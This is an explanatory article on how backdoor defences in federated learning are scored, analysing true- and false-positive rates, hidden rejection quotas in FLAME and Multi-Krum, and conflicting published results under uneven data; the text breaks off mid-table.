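# Measuring how well backdoor defences detect malicious clients in federated learning: true-positive and false-positive rates under even and uneven data

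## How client filtering works and how it is scored

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. The owners, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or household sensors. Each trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them. Whoever controls a client can send any changes they like, including ones that plant a backdoor, and there is a large literature on backdoor attacks and defences. Many of the defences rely on client filtering, in which the server scores the incoming changes, rejects those that look malicious and combines the rest. Researchers usually judge a filter by two rates, the share of malicious clients it catches and the share of honest clients it wrongly rejects.

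### One round, and what the server can see

Training runs in rounds. At the start of round *t* the server picks *n* clients at random and sends each of them the current global model $G_t$, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters). Client *i* trains this model on its own data for a few passes and returns an update $W_i$, the difference between the parameters it ended with and those it received. The server adds the average update to the old model:

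$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i$$

Some versions give more weight to clients with more data. Backdoor research mostly drops the weights because a malicious client could exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence (*BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Simulations typically have 100 clients, with ten in each round. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) suggests ten million clients or more for real systems on mobile phones, with 100 to 1,000 in each round.

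A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer chosen by the attacker when the input contains a trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a street-sign detector that works well but reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a certain sticker on it. The trigger can also be a natural feature, such as a car's green colour. To plant the backdoor, the attacker takes over one or more clients and mixes mislabelled trigger examples into their training data. The server then averages the result into the shared model.

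The server cannot look for the stickers because the images stay with the clients. It has only the updates, each with perhaps several million numbers, and nobody can spot a backdoor by reading them. Testing a client's model on clean images, if the server has any, does not help much, since a good backdoor does not change performance on those images. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides each individual update from the server. A filter then cannot inspect the updates unless its designers find a way to compare them while they are hidden.

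### How five filters decide

Five defences recur in the experiments, and they look for quite different things.

Multi-Krum filters out client updates that lie far from the others. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method it extends, Krum, which scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *f* is the number of malicious clients the server allows for. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the *m* lowest-scoring of the *n* updates, so it rejects *n* − *m* updates in every round, even when there is no attack.

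FoolsGold lowers the weight of clients whose updates are too alike, as measured by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two updates). Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, reasoned that attackers with a common goal will send similar updates while honest clients with different data will not. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) describes two further steps. One is a pardoning mechanism meant to spare honest clients, and the other is a rescaling that gives the best-scoring client a score of 1, on the assumption that at least one client is honest. None of these steps rejects a client, so measuring FoolsGold's detection rates requires choosing a cut-off weight first.

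In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small clean dataset of its own. In each round, it trains a reference update on this data and measures how far each client's update is from that reference. Dao and colleagues object that a server holding clean data contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning.

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) measures the angle between every pair of client updates and groups the updates with a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, setting the minimum cluster size to just over half the clients. The server discards every update outside the majority cluster, shrinks any remaining update that is too long, and adds random noise to the average to suppress whatever backdoor remains. The filter is meant to remove only the updates that deviate most in direction, while the noise is meant to handle the stealthier ones.

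In *BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024), the server plants a harmless backdoor in the model before sending it out, by training it on a few hundred randomly labelled images from an unrelated dataset. Honest training removes this backdoor, but a client that plants another with the same target label tends to preserve it. The server tests each returned model on the planted images, class by class, and rejects it if its accuracy on any class exceeds a threshold (95% in the tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes). *Coward* (2025), which proposes a different defence of this kind, points out that neural networks tend to put unfamiliar images into some arbitrary class with high confidence. An honest client's model might therefore exceed the threshold too.

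### The four measures

Every update in a round ends up in one of four boxes. Write TP for the number of malicious updates that the filter rejects, FN for the malicious updates it accepts, FP for the honest updates it rejects and TN for the honest updates it accepts. The true-positive rate and false-positive rate are then

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Some papers print the true-negative rate, which is 1 − FPR. The other two measures concern the trained model and ignore who got through:

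$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{trigger inputs given the attacker's label}}{\text{all trigger inputs}}$$

$$\text{main-task accuracy} = \frac{\text{ordinary test inputs labelled correctly}}{\text{all ordinary test inputs}}$$

Suppose a round has ten clients, of which only client 7 is malicious, and the filter rejects clients 2, 5 and 7. Then TP = 1, FN = 0, FP = 2 and TN = 7, so TPR is 100% and FPR is 2/9, or 22.2%. The server averages the seven remaining honest updates, and the attack fails for this round. If the filter rejects clients 2, 5 and 9 instead, TPR drops to 0% and FPR rises only to 3/9, or 33.3%. However, the attacker's update now has a weight of one seventh in the average, 43% more than the one tenth it would have had without any defence.

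With a single attacker, the TPR in any one round is either 0% or 100%, and the FPR is a multiple of one ninth. The finer figures in published tables come from pooling many rounds. In Li and Dai's main tests, the attack lasts 250 rounds with one malicious client in each, so a TPR of 0.4% means the filter caught the attacker once.

TPR does not count the benign clients a filter wrongly rejects, so a filter that rejects everyone scores 100%. It also counts every missed malicious update equally, however much harm the update does. In one test of FLAME by Nguyen and colleagues, 80 of the 200 clients were malicious and adjusted their poisoned data to blend in with the rest. The filter missed nearly all of them. The attack success rate was 100% with the filter alone, but 0% when clipping and noise were added. A defence can therefore have a very low TPR and still stop the attack through its other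 parts.

FPR has a different limitation because it counts every wrongly removed client equally. Removing a client whose data resemble everyone else's does the model little harm, but removing the only client with examples of a rare class may leave the model unable to recognise that class.

The attack success rate is closer to what a user cares about, but it cannot show which part of a defence lowered it. It also doesn't always start from zero. Dao and colleagues tested attacks that optimise the trigger against the model and found success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned anything, because the trigger already fooled the clean model. Rejecting clients could not have reduced that figure.

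Attackers try to preserve main-task accuracy, so a high value is no evidence that the model is safe. Main-task accuracy is also an average, so if accuracy on one of ten equally common classes drops from 90% to 50%, it falls by only four percentage points.

The FLAME paper, by Nguyen and colleagues, defines "TPR" as TP/(TP + FP), the share of rejected clients that are malicious. This is usually called precision, and it can be far from the true-positive rate. The paper also defines "TNR" in a non-standard way, as TN/(TN + FN), and the 2023 survey by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues repeats both formulas. For an experiment with 40 malicious clients out of 100, the FLAME paper reports a TPR of 95.2% in every setting. That figure makes little sense as a true-positive rate, because catching 38 of the 40 would give 95.0% and catching 39 would give 97.5%. It fits a filter that rejected all 40 malicious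 clients and two honest ones, since 40/42 is 95.2%. The standard TPR would then be 100% and the FPR 3.3%, a better result than the printed figure suggests. The paper also departs from its own formulas in places. Where FLAME accepts every update with half the clients malicious, the paper reports a TNR of 100%, which matches the standard definition rather than the 50% its printed formula would give. From here on, TPR means the share of malicious updates that the filter rejects.

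### Most rejected clients may be honest

Precision deserves attention in its own right, because a high TPR and a moderate FPR can coexist with a filter that is usually wrong when it rejects someone. Suppose 10% of clients are malicious, TPR is 95% and FPR is 20%. Out of 1,000 updates, 100 are malicious and the filter rejects 95 of them. The other 900 are honest and the filter rejects 180 of those. That makes 275 rejections, of which 95, or 34.5%, hit a malicious client. In general, if π is the malicious share,

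$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Honest clients are so numerous that a modest error rate among them produces far more wrong rejections than correct ones. If only 1% of clients are malicious, the same filter's precision falls to 4.6%, so only about one in 22 rejected clients is malicious.

How much low precision matters depends on what the server does after rejecting an update. If it only leaves the update out for one round, it loses some honest data, which FPR already measures. Precision matters more if the server bans the client or blames its owner. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, a study of nine filters under uneven data, list the ability to hold attackers accountable as one advantage of filtering, but at 34.5% precision the server would accuse about two honest clients for each malicious one.

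Dao and colleagues measured precision directly, in tests on CIFAR-10 where the attacker controls 10 of 100 clients and the server draws ten clients at random per round. For BackdoorIndicator they found TPRs between 67% and 100% across five attacks, with precision between 11% and 14%. As Sun and colleagues point out, the number of attackers varies from round to round, following a hypergeometric distribution (the one for draws without replacement). About a third of the rounds contain no attacker. The rest, where precision was measured, contain 1.5 on average. Rejecting all ten clients in those rounds would therefore give a TPR of 100% and a precision of about 15%, so BackdoorIndicator did no better than rejecting every client. It looks much better in Li and Dai's own experiments, where its FPR is mostly between 15% and 30%. The two sets of tests differ in their attacks, schedules and data,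 and it is hard to say which difference is responsible.

In rounds without an attacker, TPR is undefined because there are no malicious clients to detect, and every rejection is a false positive. An average over all rounds therefore needs a rule for handling these rounds. Dao and colleagues report a separate FPR for them, which seems the cleanest solution.

### Even and uneven data

Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution, and non-IID when the distributions differ between clients. Real data are usually non-IID. For example, the handwritten digits that Sun and colleagues used come from 3,383 people, each with distinctive handwriting. Clients can also differ in how much data they hold or in the quality of their images, but most experiments on filtering vary the mix of classes.

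The standard tool for this is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to one. For each class, the experimenter draws one share per client and divides that class's examples accordingly. Smaller values of the distribution's single setting, α, make the shares more uneven. The table shows made-up but typical draws for four clients and three classes of 1,000 images each.

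| | Client A | Client B | Client C | Client D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1: cats | 968 | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| α = 0.1: dogs | 0 | 715 | 1 | 284 |
| α = 0.1: ships | 12 | 0 | 0 | 988 |
| α = 10: cats | 231 | 284 | 198 | 287 |
| α = 10: dogs | 305 | 219 | 262 | 214 |
| α = 10: ships | 246 | 177 | 309 | 268 |

At α = 10 everybody has a bit of everything. At α = 0.1 client A is practically a cat specialist, and client C has 31 images in total, so the procedure makes the amounts of data uneven as well as the classes. The mathematics bears this out for larger groups. With *N* clients, a client's share of a class averages 1/*N*, and its standard deviation relative to that average is

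$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N\alpha+1}}$$

With 100 clients, the standard deviation of a client's share of a class is 3.0 times the mean at α = 0.1 and 0.31 times the mean at α = 10. Shares cannot be negative, so at α = 0.1 most clients must get almost none of a class while a few get a lot.

Each draw yields one partition, a division of the dataset among the clients. Two partitions at α = 0.1 can look very different, and a reader cannot tell from α alone which clients had unusual data. Researchers also use different values of α. Li and Dai use 0.2 by default, Dao and colleagues use 0.5, and Ye and colleagues test both 0.1 and 0.5.

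### Why honest clients start to look like outliers

Client D in the uneven half of the table has almost nothing but ships and a few dogs. During training, it can considerably reduce its errors by making the model more likely to answer "ship" for any picture, so its update pushes in that direction. Client A's update pushes towards "cat", so the two updates differ even though both clients are honest. A backdoor also produces a strong push towards one label. According to Ye and colleagues, one of their nine filters fails when classes are unevenly spread because an honest model that favours its majority class resembles a malicious model that favours the attacker's label.

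An attacker can also avoid standing out by training with a small learning rate (that is, in small steps). Li and Dai observe that on very uneven data, this can produce an update closer to some honest update than other honest updates are. No distance threshold can then separate the two groups, because tightening it removes honest clients with unusual data before it removes the attacker.

In proving Krum's guarantee, Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient (the direction in which the model ought to move). The guarantee also requires the gradient to be long compared with the scatter of honest updates around it. For ten clients and one attacker, the gradient must be at least 4.8 times as long as the typical scatter. Uneven data violate the first assumption and make the second condition harder to meet.

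A newer result does not assume that honest clients share a common distribution, but its guarantee still weakens as their updates differ more. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, about nine years after it was introduced and long after practitioners had come to prefer it to Krum. They bound the squared distance between Multi-Krum's output and the honest average by a constant times the variance of the honest updates. With ten clients, one attacker and nine updates kept, their formulas put the best possible constant between 0.5 and 2.6. The theorem limits the error in the average but does not guarantee which clients the filter rejects.

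Uneven data also causes problems for the other filters. FLTrust compares each client's update with one trained on the server's data, so an honest client whose data are very different from the server's will seem far away. FoolsGold looks for malicious clients whose updates resemble one another. Uneven data should help it by making honest clients easier to tell apart, but Ye and colleagues found that when the malicious clients' data are also uneven, their updates stop resembling one another. BackdoorIndicator has the advantage of not comparing clients with each other, but it still needs honest training to erase the planted images, whatever data a client holds.

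### What "stable" can mean

Ye and colleagues conclude that filters lack stability in detecting malicious clients. Stability can mean several things, and a filter may have one kind without the others.

Stable detection can mean that TPR and FPR stay the same when the data distribution changes, say from α = 10 to α = 0.1, under the same attack, or when the attack changes on the same data. Researchers test these two kinds of stability most often, by adding results for more distributions and attacks to a table.

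A filter's FPR may not be stable across rounds. For one common attack, Li and Dai report that BackdoorIndicator's FPR was 25.7% when the attack began at round 400, 22.2% at round 800 and 15.0% at round 1,200. They attribute the decline to honest clients' updates becoming smaller and more alike as the model matures. A single FPR for this filter therefore depends on when in training the measurement starts.

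Stability across clients describes how evenly a filter's errors are spread among clients. An FPR of 20% could mean that the filter rejects each honest client in one round out of five, or that it rejects the same fifth of honest clients in every round. In the second case, the filter would look perfectly steady from round to round.

Finally, scores can vary with the random seed, the starting number that determines which clients the server draws and how the simulation divides the data. Li and Dai repeated some of their runs five times. With BackdoorIndicator's default settings, TPR was 95.6% with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, and FPR was 22.4% with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Their main comparison of filters gives one figure per setting and no spread, so a gap of a few points between two entries there may be due to chance.

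## FLAME in the BackdoorIndicator experiments: a rejection quota that ties the two rates together

Li and Dai begin their case for BackdoorIndicator with a test that FLAME fails. They split CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients (α = 0.2) and draw ten per round. For 250 rounds, starting at round 1,200, one of the ten is malicious and trains the model to give the attacker's label to any picture containing a small fixed pattern of pixels. Honest clients use a learning rate of 0.05. The attacker's learning rate varies between runs, and FLAME's results vary greatly with it.

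| Attacker's learning rate | TPR | FPR | Attack success with FLAME | Attack success with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 44.2% | 83.0% | 66.8% |
| 0.025 | 1.6% | 44.0% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| 0.04 | 38.8% | 40.1% | 90.8% | 79.3% |
| 0.055 | 100.0% | 33.6% | 13.0% | 88.1% |

Li and Dai point out that FLAME detects the attacker less often as the learning rate drops, and that its FPR is high throughout. A stricter threshold normally catches more attackers but also rejects more honest clients, so TPR and FPR rise together. In these experiments, FPR falls as TPR rises, but only by about ten percentage points across the full range of TPR.

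### Four rejections in every round

This is what happens when a filter rejects the same number of clients whatever it finds. Suppose it rejects *r* of the *n* updates in each round, and *k* of the *n* are malicious. On average it catches *k* · TPR of the malicious ones. The other rejections must hit honest clients, of whom there are *n* − *k*, so

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{r - k\,\text{TPR}}{n-k}$$

With *r* = 4, *n* = 10 and *k* = 1, the FPR is (4 − TPR)/9. It is 44.4% if the filter never rejects the attacker and 33.3% if it always does, because each time it rejects the attacker, it rejects one fewer honest client.

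The value *r* = 4 is inferred from the published figures, so it needs checking. Li and Dai also ran Multi-Krum, which rejects a fixed number of updates by design, in the same four settings. The table compares the FPRs they report with the FPRs the formula gives.

| Attacker's learning rate | FLAME: TPR | FPR reported | FPR calculated | Multi-Krum: TPR | FPR reported | FPR calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
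| 0.01 | 0.0% | 44.2% | 44.4% | 0.0% | 44.2% | 44.4% |
| 0.025 | 1.6% | 44.0% | 44.3% | 0.4% | 44.2% | 44.4% |
| 0.04 | 38.8% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 7.6% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 0.055 | 100.0% | 33.6% | 33.3% | 100.0% | 33.6% | 33.3% |

The calculation is never off by more than 0.3 points. Multi-Krum shows the same small gaps as FLAME, so they probably come from the way the rounds were counted. The formula also works on more even data. At α = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.055, it gives an FPR of 38.4% for FLAME, from a TPR of 54.4%, and 41.7% for Multi-Krum, from a TPR of 24.4%. Both FPRs match those Li and Dai report.

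So in these runs the FPR can be calculated directly from the TPR. The drop in FPR from 44.2% to 33.6% is not evidence that FLAME got better at recognising honest clients. Even a filter that always identified the attacker would have an FPR of 33.3% if it had to reject four clients.

### Where the quota comes from

The figures imply that Li and Dai set Multi-Krum to keep six updates. With one attacker per round, it could have kept nine, and a perfect choice of clients would then have given an FPR of zero. Most of Multi-Krum's FPR here therefore comes from this setting.

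FLAME has no such setting, but its clustering rule has a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues set the minimum cluster size to *n*/2 + 1. With ten clients, the minimum is six, so FLAME can reject at most four.

The way FLAME's clustering algorithm works helps explain why it tends to reach that maximum. According to the documentation of hdbscan, the software library whose version Nguyen and colleagues follow, the algorithm links all the points together and then gradually lowers the distance at which it allows a link, so the group splits as links break. If a split produces a piece smaller than the minimum size, the algorithm treats this as points "falling out of a cluster", and the larger piece still counts as the same cluster. Ten updates cannot form two groups of six, so FLAME only ever has one cluster, which loses outlying members until it reaches the minimum size. According to Nguyen and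 colleagues, the algorithm then picks the version of the cluster with the most even density. Judging by the reported rates, this was nearly always the smallest one allowed in Li and Dai's runs.

Nguyen and colleagues criticise earlier defences that always sort clients into two groups and discard the smaller one, because those defences remove many honest clients when nobody is attacking. FLAME would have the same problem if it also rejected four of ten clients in a round without an attacker, since its FPR for that round would be 40%.

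FLAME can reject fewer clients than its quota allows. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with 100 clients, it apparently rejected 42, when the rule would have allowed 49. It also rejected fewer than the maximum in Li and Dai's tests with several attackers per round. FLAME caught none of the attackers in the three runs below, so the formula reduces to 4/(10 − *k*).

| Malicious clients among the ten | FPR if FLAME rejects four | FPR reported | Average number rejected |
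|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 3.9 |
| 4 | 66.7% | 61.6% | 3.7 |
| 6 | 100.0% | 77.8% | 3.1 |

The last column comes from turning the formula round, which works for any filter:

$$r = k\,\text{TPR} + (n-k)\,\text{FPR}$$

For FLAME's four runs with a single attacker, this gives between 3.98 and 4.02 rejections per round.

### Comparison with random rejection

A useful baseline is a filter that ignores the updates and rejects four of the ten clients at random. Every client then has a 40% chance of rejection, malicious or not, so TPR and FPR are both 40%. FLAME does worse than this at the lowest learning rate, with a TPR of 0% and an FPR of 44.2%.

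Over 250 rounds, random rejection would catch the attacker about 100 times, with a standard deviation of about eight. FLAME caught it 0, 4, 97 and 250 times in the four runs. The run with 97 catches has a TPR of 38.8%, which is about what random rejection would achieve. FLAME was not necessarily choosing at random in that run, since it may have consistently caught the attacker in some rounds and missed it in others.

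A filter can do worse than random rejection when the attacker uses a small learning rate, which, as Li and Dai note, keeps the attacker's model close to the global model. If the honest updates all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, any two of them are √2, or about 1.41, apart. An attacker's update with almost no length is only about 1 from each of them. Because it is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, a filter that removes outliers will remove it last.

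If the attacker's update has length *a* and is at right angles to the others, its distance from each honest update is √(1 + *a*²). This exceeds 1.41 only when *a* is greater than 1, meaning the attacker's update is longer than the honest ones. In the experiment, FLAME and Multi-Krum both went from mostly missing the attacker to always catching it as its learning rate rose from 0.04 to 0.055. The honest clients used 0.05. The match may be partly luck, since real updates are not at right angles and their length does not depend only on the learning rate.

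The algorithm printed in the FLAME paper measures the angles between the clients' whole models, not between their updates. These models all start from the same global model, so a client that moves only a little from it ends up at a small angle to everyone else. This gives short updates an advantage they should not have if FLAME compared the updates themselves, because the angle between two updates does not depend on their length.

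### TPR minus FPR

TPR minus FPR, known as Youden's index, shows whether a filter does better than chance. It is zero for a filter that rejects clients at random, however many it rejects, and 100 points for a perfect filter. A negative value means the filter is more likely to reject an honest client than a malicious one. In FLAME's four runs, the index is −44.2, −42.4, −1.3 and +66.4 points.

For a filter with a quota, the formula turns the difference into

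$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = \frac{n\,\text{TPR} - r}{n-k}$$

which is positive only if TPR is above *r*/*n*. With four rejections among ten clients and one attacker, the highest possible score is 66.7 points, so FLAME's last run was practically perfect within its quota.

TPR minus FPR is a limited check. A filter that rejects nobody lets every attack through, and one that rejects everybody stops training, yet both score zero. The difference also gives a point of TPR the same weight as a point of FPR, regardless of how much harm a missed attacker or a rejected honest client does. A filter with a good score can also still have low precision.

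The score also does not cover the parts of a defence that do not reject clients. In the same four runs, Li and Dai tested DeepSight, a filter that checks each client's model for signs of which labels the client trained on. DeepSight scored between −0.1 and +4.4 points, so its rejections were hardly better than random. Attack success was nevertheless lower, at 31% to 50% compared with 67% to 88% without a defence. DeepSight also shrinks updates that exceed a length limit, which might explain part of the reduction.

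### A failing filter helps the attacker

If FLAME rejects four honest clients and accepts the attacker, the attacker's share of the average rises from one tenth to one sixth.

Li and Dai use this to explain why attack success rose when they switched FLAME on. In the three runs with the lowest learning rates, it rose by 16.2, 9.8 and 11.5 percentage points. With Multi-Krum, which missed the attacker even more often, it rose by 19.9, 13.0 and 14.2 points. The filters reduced attack success only at the highest learning rate, from 88.1% to 13.0% with FLAME and to 9.3% with Multi-Krum. The paper's wider set of attacks shows the same tendency, with some exceptions.

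Nguyen and colleagues had already observed in other people's defences that a filter which removes many honest updates and misses the poisoned ones increases the malicious share of those that remain, and can make an attack more successful than it would be with no defence. FLAME's clipping and noise were supposed to prevent this, but they were not enough in these runs. Clipping can't do much against an attacker who trains with a small learning rate, because it only shortens updates that are longer than the median, and such an attacker's updates tend to be short.

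The random baseline also marks the point at which a quota starts to reduce the attacker's influence. An attacker that gets through with probability 1 − TPR, and then has a weight of 1/(*n* − *r*), has an average weight of

$$\frac{1-\text{TPR}}{n-r}$$

This is below the undefended 1/*n* only if TPR is greater than *r*/*n*, which is 40% here. If the filter does no better than rejecting clients at random, the server loses four clients' data without reducing the attacker's average weight.

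Average weight does not fully explain attack success. At a learning rate of 0.04 it was 10.2%, almost the same as without a defence, yet attack success was 11.5 points higher. One possible reason is that Li and Dai measure success when the attack stops, so the last few rounds matter most, and an attacker accepted in those rounds has a weight of one sixth. Another is that FLAME rejects the honest clients whose updates differ most from the rest, and those clients might have done more to overwrite the backdoor. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from ordinary variation between runs.

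The effect is larger when there are more attackers. When four of the ten clients were malicious and FLAME missed all of them, the reported FPR implies that the malicious share of the average rose from 40% to about 63%. Attack success rose from 89.2% without a defence to 97.3% with FLAME.

### The same pattern with 20 clients

Quotas also explain some of the most striking figures in a more recent comparison. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, tested their own defence against seven others in a federation of 20 clients, four of them malicious, with everyone taking part in every round. FLAME's minimum cluster size is then 11, so it can reject at most nine clients. If it catches all four attackers, the formula gives

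$$\text{FPR} = \frac{9-4}{20-4} = 31.25\%$$

The comparison covers four image datasets and three attacks. In all twelve combinations, FLAME's TPR is at least 99.8% and its FPR is between 31.4% and 32.0%.

The other filter that seems to have a quota is Snowball, introduced by Qin, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Resisting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Bidirectional Elections and Individual Perspective*. Unlike most filters, Snowball first selects a few updates to trust and then gradually adds others. Its FPR in the comparison is 87.6% or 87.7% in every combination. Rejecting 14 of the 16 honest clients would give 87.5%, so Snowball apparently kept just two clients out of 20.

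The most common FPRs in the published table are 31.9% for FLAME and 87.6% for Snowball, slightly above the calculated values of 31.25% and 87.5%. Rejecting every client in just one of a run's 100 rounds would account for the difference in each case.

If FLAME fills its quota and catches all four attackers, it will reject five honest clients whether the data are even or uneven. Abacha and colleagues attribute these false positives to uneven data, which may well affect which honest clients FLAME rejects but is not needed to explain how many. The figures also barely change between handwritten digits and photographs in 100 classes, which would be surprising if they measured how hard it was to tell honest clients from malicious ones.

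The lost data still matter. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with Snowball averaged 54.9% main-task accuracy, compared with 90.1% for undefended training. But Abacha and colleagues had removed a warm-up stage from Snowball to fit their limit of 100 rounds. Qin and colleagues report that the full method affects accuracy only slightly, so the 88% may not hold for Snowball in general.

The two filters have nearly identical TPRs, but FLAME's is much less likely to occur by chance. Rejecting nine of 20 clients at random would catch all four attackers in only 2.6% of rounds, compared with 63% when rejecting 18. TPR minus FPR reflects this difference, at about 68 percentage points for FLAME and 12 for Snowball.

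FLAME's TPR is near-perfect here, whereas Li and Dai found a TPR of 0%. One difference is that Abacha and colleagues had malicious clients train for five passes over their data and honest clients for only two. More training usually means a longer update, which would put the attackers on the outside of the group.

The lowest FPR that a quota allows also depends on the number of attackers. If only one of the 20 clients were malicious, FLAME would reject at least 8 of the 19 benign clients, an FPR of 42.1%. This is about 11 percentage points higher than the lowest possible FPR with four attackers. The FPRs of such filters are therefore comparable across papers only if the numbers of clients and attackers are the same.

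### What FPR measures without a quota

A filter that uses a threshold can reject more or fewer clients depending on the evidence, and may reject none. Its FPR then measures how often honest clients cross the threshold. FPR can change without any change in TPR, and it can show whether uneven data make honest clients look suspicious.

BackdoorIndicator is a filter of this kind. In the four runs with different learning rates, its TPR was between 96.0% and 99.2% and its FPR between 15.0% and 21.2%, or 2.3 to 2.9 rejections per round. Nothing in its design forces it to reject an honest client, so these false positives are classification errors. However, lowering the threshold would raise both rates.

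A filter may also have a low FPR simply because it rejects few clients. RFLBAT, which compresses the updates to a few dimensions and discards outliers, had an FPR of 12% to 13% in the same runs, compared with 44% for FLAME, because it rejected only about 1.2 clients per round. It caught the attacker at most 2% of the time. Its TPR minus FPR was between −11 and −12 points, so it too did worse than random rejection.

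Readers can often spot a quota in a published table by calculating the average number of rejections per round. If that number stays the same while TPR changes a lot, as it does for FLAME, the filter almost certainly has a quota. The test does not work if TPR hardly changes. RFLBAT's rejections are also nearly constant, but its TPR stays close to zero, so this could mean that about the same number of honest clients look unusual in each run.

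## Two experiments that disagree about uneven data

FLAME's quota explains its FPR, but not when it catches the attacker. Even data should make the attacker easier to detect, because honest updates then resemble one another and a malicious one should stand out. *Coward* reports this for CIFAR-10, while Li and Dai report the opposite. In both tests, one of the ten clients in each round is malicious and uses a small visible pattern as its trigger. Li and Dai's figures are for an attacker's learning rate of 0.055.

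| Li and Dai: α | TPR | Attack success | *Coward*: α | TPR | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100.0% | 13.0% | 0.3 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 10.5% | 0.6 | 69.0% | 87.2% |
| 0.9 | 54.4% | 90.6% | 0.9 | 99.0% | 9.9% |

According to the left half of the table, FLAME stops the attack on very uneven data and fails on fairly even data. The right half shows the opposite. Catching the attacker in 54% to 69% of rounds did not stop the attack in either test, since attack success stayed above 87%.

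Li and Dai note that FLAME does better as data become less even, but they give no reason. This is hard to reconcile with their main comparison, where they attribute the failure of most filters to small learning rates combined with very uneven data. At the learning rate of 0.025, FLAME's TPR was 1.6% at α = 0.2 and 0.4% at α = 0.9, so more even data did not improve it.

### What differs between the two setups

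| | Li and Dai | *Coward* |
|---|---|---|
| Values of α | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 |
| Honest clients' learning rate | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Attacker's learning rate | 0.055 | 0.03 |
| Attacker's rate ÷ honest rate | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Honest clients' local training | 2 iterations | 2 epochs |
| Attack starts | round 1,200 | round 1,000 |
| Attack lasts | 250 rounds | 200 rounds |
| Clients' weights in the printed formula | equal | by amount of data |
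| Clients FLAME rejects per round (calculated) | 4 | 4 |

An epoch is one pass over a client's data, and Li and Dai's "iterations" are probably the same thing. *Coward* follows their settings where it does not state its own, so the list may be nearly complete.

The values of α cannot be the whole explanation because the papers' results also differ at α = 0.9, which both tested. The quota cannot be the whole explanation either, because it is the same in all six runs.

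FLAME is very sensitive to the attacker's learning rate relative to the honest rate, which could explain the disagreement at α = 0.2 and α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.9. When Li and Dai raised the attacker's rate from 0.8 to 1.1 times the honest rate, TPR went from 38.8% to 100% at α = 0.2 and from 1.6% to 99.6% at α = 0.5. *Coward* used a ratio of 1.0, and its TPRs of 62% and 69% fall within those ranges. At α = 0.9, however, the same increase raised TPR from 1.2% to only 54.4%. If TPR depended only on α and this ratio, and rose with the ratio, *Coward* should have found at most 54.4% there, but it found 99.0%.

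The starting round has a similar problem. Honest updates shrink and become more alike during training, so a later attack should be easier to spot. Yet FLAME caught Li and Dai's attack less often at α = 0.9, even though it started later. They also compared attacks starting at rounds 400, 800 and 1,200, but used an attacker's learning rate of 0.025. FLAME's TPR was then 0%, 0% and 1.6%, which is too low to show much about the effect of the starting round.

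The round number may also be a poor measure of training progress. In *Coward*, the CIFAR-10 model reached 91.8% main-task accuracy with FLAME at α = 0.3, while Li and Dai's reached 87.9% without a defence at α = 0.2. If *Coward*'s model was closer to its final state, honest clients with fairly even data may have had little left to learn and sent short updates, which would have exposed the attacker. Neither paper tests this guess. The different averaging weights could also matter, because they change the global model from which every client starts the next round.

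Chance could also explain the disagreement. Each value of α needs a new partition, which changes the attacker's data as well as everyone else's. If one client is malicious throughout, 250 rounds still test only one attacker in one partition. Multi-Krum's results from the same series of tests make chance more plausible. At an attacker's learning rate of 0.055, Li and Dai report TPRs of 100% at α = 0.2, 5.2% at α = 0.5 and 24.4% at α = 0.9. A gradual change in the evenness of the data seems unlikely to produce that sequence. In *Coward*, by contrast, Multi-Krum's TPR rises along with FLAME's, from 57.5% to 62.0% and then 93.5%.

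### An experiment that would decide

The easiest place to start is α = 0.9, where the two papers can be compared directly. Someone could repeat Li and Dai's run on, say, ten partitions. If TPR varied between about 54% and 99% across partitions, that variation would be enough to explain the disagreement at this α. If TPR stayed near 54%, they could switch to *Coward*'s learning rates, then its starting round and its weights, to see which change raises TPR to 99%.

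Explaining the reversal would take more runs, with both setups using the same values of α, the same partitions and the same attacking client. Five values of α with ten partitions each would require 100 runs across the two setups. If TPR fell with α in one setup and rose in the other, the settings would be the cause, and further runs could vary the learning rates and starting round in combination. If the two curves agreed, the published reversal was probably due to the partitions.

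### The same filter on other datasets

Both papers also tested FLAME on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) and EMNIST (handwritten characters). The table shows FLAME's TPR from the most uneven data to the most even.

| | CIFAR-100 | EMNIST |
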